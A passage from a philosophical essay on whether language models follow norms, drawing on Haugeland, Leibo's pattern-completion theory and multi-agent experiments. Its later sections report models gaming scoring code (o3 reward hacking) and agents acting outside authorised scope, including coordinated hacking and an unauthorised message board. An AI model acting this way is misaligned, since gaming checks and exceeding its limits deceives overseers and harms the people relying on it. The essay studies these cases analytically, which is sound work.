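3. Only a reader with a self that matters to her, and that such things could damage, can understand them.
4. Computers have no self that matters to them.
5. So computers can't understand many ordinary texts.

Haugeland argued that, outside narrow domains such as chess and airline reservations, ordinary conversation is as full of these matters as literature is. This counts against a programmer's hope of starting with simple conversation and leaving the rat for later. He was more cautious about the fourth step. He wrote that machines lacked a personality "at present", which leaves open the possibility that a later machine could have one.

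### After computers passed the tests

The argument has fared badly as a prediction about what computers could do. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly identified the raincoat as the wet thing and explained why the sentence would be confusing otherwise. A current model would probably also choose the right German word for "sheepish", since its training text contains many descriptions of embarrassed people.

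One response is that the tests measured something else. The Winograd Schema Challenge, set up in 2011, required computers to work out what an ambiguous word referred to. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. The designers thought that only a system that could think in a full-bodied sense would pass, but language models had passed by 2021. Browning and LeCun argue in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that resolving such ambiguities tests competence with language, not common sense in general. The same could be true of Haugeland's rat. Choosing a word for "sheepish" may only require knowing how people write about embarrassment.

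The problem with this response is that if good performance never counts as evidence of understanding, no future test could show that a computer understands anything. In *Personhood and AI*, the philosopher Jacob Browning (2024) gives critics something more definite to look for. He contrasts the idea of a person as a sophisticated thinker with the idea of a person as someone who is autonomous, responds to norms and can be culpable. He argues that language models fail the second standard, and points to outputs that are dishonest, inconsistent and offensive.

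People are often dishonest, inconsistent and offensive too, and nobody concludes that they aren't culpable, so the evidence would have to concern what happens afterwards. A woman who contradicts herself is usually bothered when a friend points it out, and may still be bothered the next day. Browning has since returned to the question using the baseball diamond from Haugeland's "The Intentionality All-Stars". In an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, he draws on Immanuel Kant to explain his doubts.

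Lemelin defends Haugeland differently, accepting that language models meet the first three requirements but denying that this brings them closer to the fourth. Lemelin thinks caring transforms the other capacities, so a person and a model that give the same answer aren't doing the same thing. This contrasts with what Lemelin calls an additive view, on which human understanding is the model's kind of processing plus something extra, such as a sense of self.

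Engineers often reply that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though in different ways. Lemelin objects that this comparison assumes the two capacities are equivalent. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that they aren't equivalent. Outward performance is enough for some activities, such as flying, but not for others, such as grieving. A hired mourner can weep as convincingly as the widow without grieving. Norms seem to involve both sorts of activity. A fork on the left is in the right place whoever put it there, but feeling bound to put it there may be more like grief.

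### What would count as caring

Haugeland's 1979 essay describes a being that cares about itself as an enduring whole and can therefore care about guilt, folly or self-respect. His later notion of existential commitment adds a readiness to give up a practice whose standards can't be met. In Lemelin's example, a biologist who had to give up her whole framework would also lose much of her sense of who she was.

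Someone who cares whether she is right has something other than survival at stake. A robot that had to keep its battery charged, or a chatbot that resisted deletion, would have something to protect, but that wouldn't make it care whether it was right.

Caring in this sense seems to require at least that a system's past continue to affect it. Language models meet this condition only to a limited extent. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set in training, and a correction in one conversation ordinarily leaves them unchanged. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, which is closer to having a past. Caring also seems to require that failure matter to the system, which is much harder to establish. Training changes a model's weights when its answers score badly, but that isn't enough to show that failure matters to it, since a thermostat also changes when the room gets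 cold.

In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland drew a simpler contrast between people, who can refuse to follow a rule, and computers, which can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority, as long as the code is well-formed. Language models complicate this contrast because they sometimes decline a user's request, even though no programmer wrote a line of code for each refusal. The computer running the model still executes every instruction, but a person's neurons also keep firing when she refuses an order.

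Haugeland insisted on looking at whole systems. The philosopher John Searle had imagined following rules for manipulating Chinese sentences so well that he seemed fluent, though he understood no Chinese. Haugeland objected that Searle was only playing the part of the processor, and that nobody had claimed the processor would understand. By the same reasoning, a whole system might be able to refuse things even though its processor can't. It is better to ask whether a model's refusals express anything it cares about, which the contrast with obedient computers doesn't settle.

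### What each explanation predicts

If language is what matters, a model should learn most human norms from training on human text. This prediction has held up well for ordinary common sense. As Leibo and colleagues recalled in 2024, AI safety researchers once worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. They expected to have to specify such distinctions in advance. Language models already distinguish litter from lost property, and a user can tell one to act as a human janitor would.

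The three claims about language predict different things about artificial agents. If language constitutes norms, a model that can give reasons and keep track of what follows from them is already following rules. If language mainly transmits norms, models should know the norms people write about and do worse with those they pass on only by example. If language equips the mind to govern itself, a model should follow an unfamiliar rule more reliably when it writes out its reasoning before it acts. None of the three predicts that a model would look for rules nobody had given it.

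Florid control is harder to apply to a language model, which has no biology relative to which a goal could be arbitrary. The closest thing it has to hunger is the objective that its training rewarded, such as finishing tasks or getting approval. A rule would then be arbitrary if following it doesn't serve that objective. Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) never to create a file whose name begins with "q", but the agent's fastest tool creates only such files. An agent with florid control would use a slower tool and accept a lower score.

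But developers also reward models for following instructions, so the agent may resemble the dog that balances a biscuit on its nose. A convincing test would use a kind of rule that developers had never rewarded the agent for keeping. Such rules are hard to find when obedience is a large part of the training.

The test is harder to pass on long tasks. If an agent has an independent 99.9% chance of keeping the rule at each step, it has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of keeping it throughout a 500-step task. With a 99.99% chance at each step, this rises to about 95%, but it falls back to about 61% if the task takes 5,000 steps. So an agent that seems reliable in short conversations could still break a rule in many of its longer tasks.

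If commitment is needed, the most informative cases are those where a standard can't be met. A programmer might have to make software pass 20 tests, one of which has a mistake that prevents any correct program from passing. A committed programmer rechecks her work, fixes what she can and reports that the test is broken. An agent that quietly rewrites the test so that its program passes is like a chess player who ignores an impossible bishop. An honest report from an agent would be weaker evidence of commitment than the programmer's, because developers can reward honest reports without giving the agent anything to lose.

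Models first learn to continue human writing, which is a kind of imitation, and then developers reward some answers and discourage others, which resembles censure. According to both conformism and Heyes's account, something like this could be enough for compliance. But the pressure comes mostly from developers, as it came from the inspectors in Winning's factory, whom nobody inspected. A model might therefore keep many human norms without belonging to the community that upholds them.

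### Norms as patterns to complete

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that people and models follow norms in fundamentally different ways. Their 2024 paper begins from the two descriptions of human beings that Haugeland took from Aristotle in 1982. They grant that machines now use words, but argue that whether machines also take part in a community depends partly on whether people recognize the machines' behaviour as appropriate.

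In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism they call predictive pattern completion. They model a person as an actor playing herself, with something like a language model in her brain. She decides what to do by completing the answers to a series of questions.

1. What is going on here?
2. Who am I in this setting, for example a guest or a host?
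3. How do people like me usually behave at such times?

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come up in many more situations. If she saw an apple and a plate instead, she wouldn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because years of experience have already trained that into the network.

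Leibo and colleagues say a convention exists when precedent shapes how likely the network is to produce a particular action in a given context. For example, if someone could edit Alice's memories so that everyone she had watched used the right hand instead of the left, she would become more likely to use her right.

On this theory, a sanction is any socially caused information that makes the less likely of two actions the more likely one. Suppose Ana is laying a table, and the chance that she puts the fork on the right is 0.6. She overhears the host say that forks on the right look odd, and the chance falls to 0.2. The remark worked as a sanction, although the host neither rewarded nor punished her. Similarly, someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately may change what the friend expects of prime ministers, without doing anything to the prime minister. People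 also have to learn which remarks and gestures express disapproval, so nothing is inherently a punishment.

In Haugeland's account of conformism, creatures censure one another directly. Leibo and colleagues improve on this account in one respect, because they can explain how a newcomer learns a norm by watching others get into trouble. They conjecture that a population of such actors would tend to keep its norms and that newcomers would adopt them.

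They also claim that their theory is simpler than theories in which people maximize some reward, because nobody has to specify the reward. But their theory replaces the reward with an enormous trained network. Almost any behaviour completes some pattern, so unless researchers can say beforehand which pattern a situation will call up, the theory can fit whatever people do. The supporting evidence from brain recordings is also indirect. In one study, people listening to a podcast showed signs of predicting each word before they heard it. This suggests that people understand speech partly through prediction, but it is little help in explaining why they follow norms such as waiting for the host before eating.

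The theory also cannot settle the dispute between Clark and Haugeland about which came first, because its actors begin with language and culture already in place. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they have less to say about where culture came from.

Haugeland might have recognized their third question, since Heidegger's "the anyone" also consists of what people like us do. He would have asked what happens when people like us are wrong. Leibo and colleagues answer that some communities, including scientific ones, have norms that require members to correct their beliefs against the physical world. A young astronomer records a reading that doesn't fit expectations because that is what astronomers do. This covers ordinary responsibility quite well, but it is less convincing in a crisis, when astronomers disagree about what an astronomer should do. One could complete the pattern by defending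 Newton and another by imitating past revolutionaries, and the theory gives neither a reason to think the other is mistaken.

### Responding to norms and owning them

*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be responsible for what it does. It can't be necessary, because people hold one another to account precisely when someone hasn't conformed. It isn't sufficient, because the action also has to stand in the right relation to the agent. A responsible agent can make mistakes, as long as others can get it to see them as mistakes and respond appropriately.

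If a chatbot apologizes for an offensive word when a user objects, then uses the word again with the next user, it is unclear whether it recognized a mistake, even though the apology suggests it did. It responded to the norm without adopting it as its own, like a hotel guest who takes off her shoes in one room because of a sign and forgets to in the next.

It is also unclear who should take responsibility. Haugeland blamed his imaginary hive rather than its bees because punishment changed the hive. By that test, the offender is the trained model, which developers can retrain, or perhaps the company, which courts can fine. The chatbot that apologized in a particular conversation doesn't qualify, because the conversation ends before anyone can reform it.

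Owning a norm need not involve facing the collapse of a science. A system that applied a correction in new situations, objected when other systems broke the norm, and kept to it even when its instructions conflicted with it would be doing much of what people do when they own a norm. Haugeland would still ask whether any of this mattered to the system, but he could ask the same about a human colleague, and people usually answer that question by watching how she behaves.

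### Conventions among agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents could develop their own conventions. In each round, two agents separately chose a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. Even so, whole groups came to use the same name. Groups settled on some names more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference between them. A small number of agents that always used a different name could sometimes convert the rest. In a comparable experiment with people, which Leibo and colleagues cite, a minority of about 25% was enough.

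This is good evidence that agents can reach a convention without a leader, but not that they have a norm in Haugeland's sense. The agents gained by matching, so the result is a convention of the kind Lewis described, and no agent could scold another for using the wrong name. The result also doesn't show that the agents hunger for norms, because the researchers set them a problem that a convention would solve.

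In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied agents that could give some of their resources to another agent, which received twice the amount. The most successful agents in each generation survived, and new ones could learn from their strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish another agent by reducing its resources, the Claude groups did better still, but the Gemini and GPT-4o groups didn't benefit.

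Punishment therefore helped some artificial societies uphold cooperation. All three models had learned from human text, so their differences suggest that such training alone doesn't determine how a group of agents will use punishment. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. The game also concerns sharing, which has an obvious use, so it didn't let agents punish breaches of a norm with no obvious use, such as which side the fork goes on.

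### Judging what is appropriate

Models do very well at judging other people's conduct. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked models how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. They compared each model's answers, and each human participant's, with people's average judgement.

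| Model | Share of human participants whom the model outperformed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (first study) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (second study) | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 (second study) | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (second study) | 96.0% |

The result strongly supports the claim that language transmits norms, because these systems predicted what people would think of someone's conduct at a funeral or a job interview without ever having attended one. It also suggests that people write down more of their unspoken norms than one might expect, if only by describing what happens when someone breaks them.

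Using averages favours the models to some extent, because a model learns from the writing of millions of people, while each participant mostly knows her own circle. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, which may mean that text contains little evidence of some norms. Most importantly, the study tested knowledge of norms, which doesn't require any intention to keep them, since an anthropologist could predict a village's table manners perfectly without intending to follow them.

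### Stating a rule and breaking it

The clearest evidence that a model can know a rule and still break it comes from programming. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described how OpenAI's model o3 sometimes got high scores by cheating. For example, it might tamper with the code that timed its program instead of making the program faster. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% at a larger set of software tasks. After o3 had cheated, METR's researchers asked it whether it had done what the user wanted, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

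The model cheated far more often when it could see exactly how its work would be scored. This resembles the behavior of the chimpanzees that couldn't point to the smaller amount while looking at the sweets. But the model may have cheated more just because cheating is easier when the scoring method is visible.

In more recent cases, agents have acted outside the limits of their task. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

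The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This news is less informative about norms than the o3 result, because it gives no rate of violations and doesn't establish what the model would have answered if asked where its authority ended. A model this capable could presumably have repeated its instructions, but that is easier than recognizing every action that falls outside them.

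In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

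Every explanation can fit these cases. Florid control predicts that the pull of a trained objective can overcome a rule, which would explain the agents' interest in the scorer. Haugeland could say that the agents had nothing at stake in staying within bounds, so they abandoned the rule as soon as it became inconvenient. Conformism could explain why hundreds of agents joined in once others had started. But about 500 didn't, and agents running on similar models might have acted alike without influencing one another.

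Someone who thinks that language equips the mind could still explain these results. They could say that the rule had dropped out of the text the agent was working from, as a guest absorbed in conversation might forget to wait for the host. A limit such as "stay within your authorized scope" also leaves much to interpretation. The o3 result is harder to explain in this way, but the model may have recognized its cheating only when METR asked about it. The results do show that being able to state a norm is not enough to ensure that an agent keeps it.

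Leibo and colleagues could explain in two ways why an agent in a hacking test goes out of bounds. In 2024 they wrote that when language models fail, they seem to have forgotten which part they are playing. The agent may start playing a hacker, and hackers in stories don't stay within bounds. Their 2026 paper adds that implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network, tend to override explicit ones, which people can put into words. Similarly, changing a model's weights affects its behaviour more reliably than instructing it does. A habit of raising the score could therefore override an instruction to stay within bounds.

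More reasoning wouldn't necessarily help. Leibo and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people had to work out from a table of figures whether a gun ban had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers could use their skill to explain away results that conflicted with their politics. An agent that writes out its reasoning might likewise find an argument that its task permits what its instructions forbid.

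The explanations differ more clearly over what would reduce the violations.

| Explanation | Why the agent breaks a rule it can state | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Language equips the mind | It has lost track of the rule or can't tell whether it applies | Stating the rule clearly again before each step |
| Florid control | The objective that training rewarded outweighs the rule | Hiding the score, or making violations less rewarding |
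| Commitment | Nothing is at stake for it in keeping the rule | Nothing that leaves it indifferent, at least in unfamiliar cases |
| Conformism | Other agents are breaking the rule | Separating the agents, or showing it others that comply |
| Pattern completion | It is playing a part in which people break such rules | Changing the role, or training it on the rule |

Researchers would have to vary these one at a time, because a single change can do several things. A reminder before each step might draw the agent's attention back to the rule, but it might also make the situation resemble a formal inspection, where people behave carefully. It would also help to use a pointless rule, such as the ban on file names that begin with "q", because few stories are about people obeying a rule like that. By contrast, models have learned from a great deal of writing about hacking and fraud, and developers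 train them specifically to avoid both.
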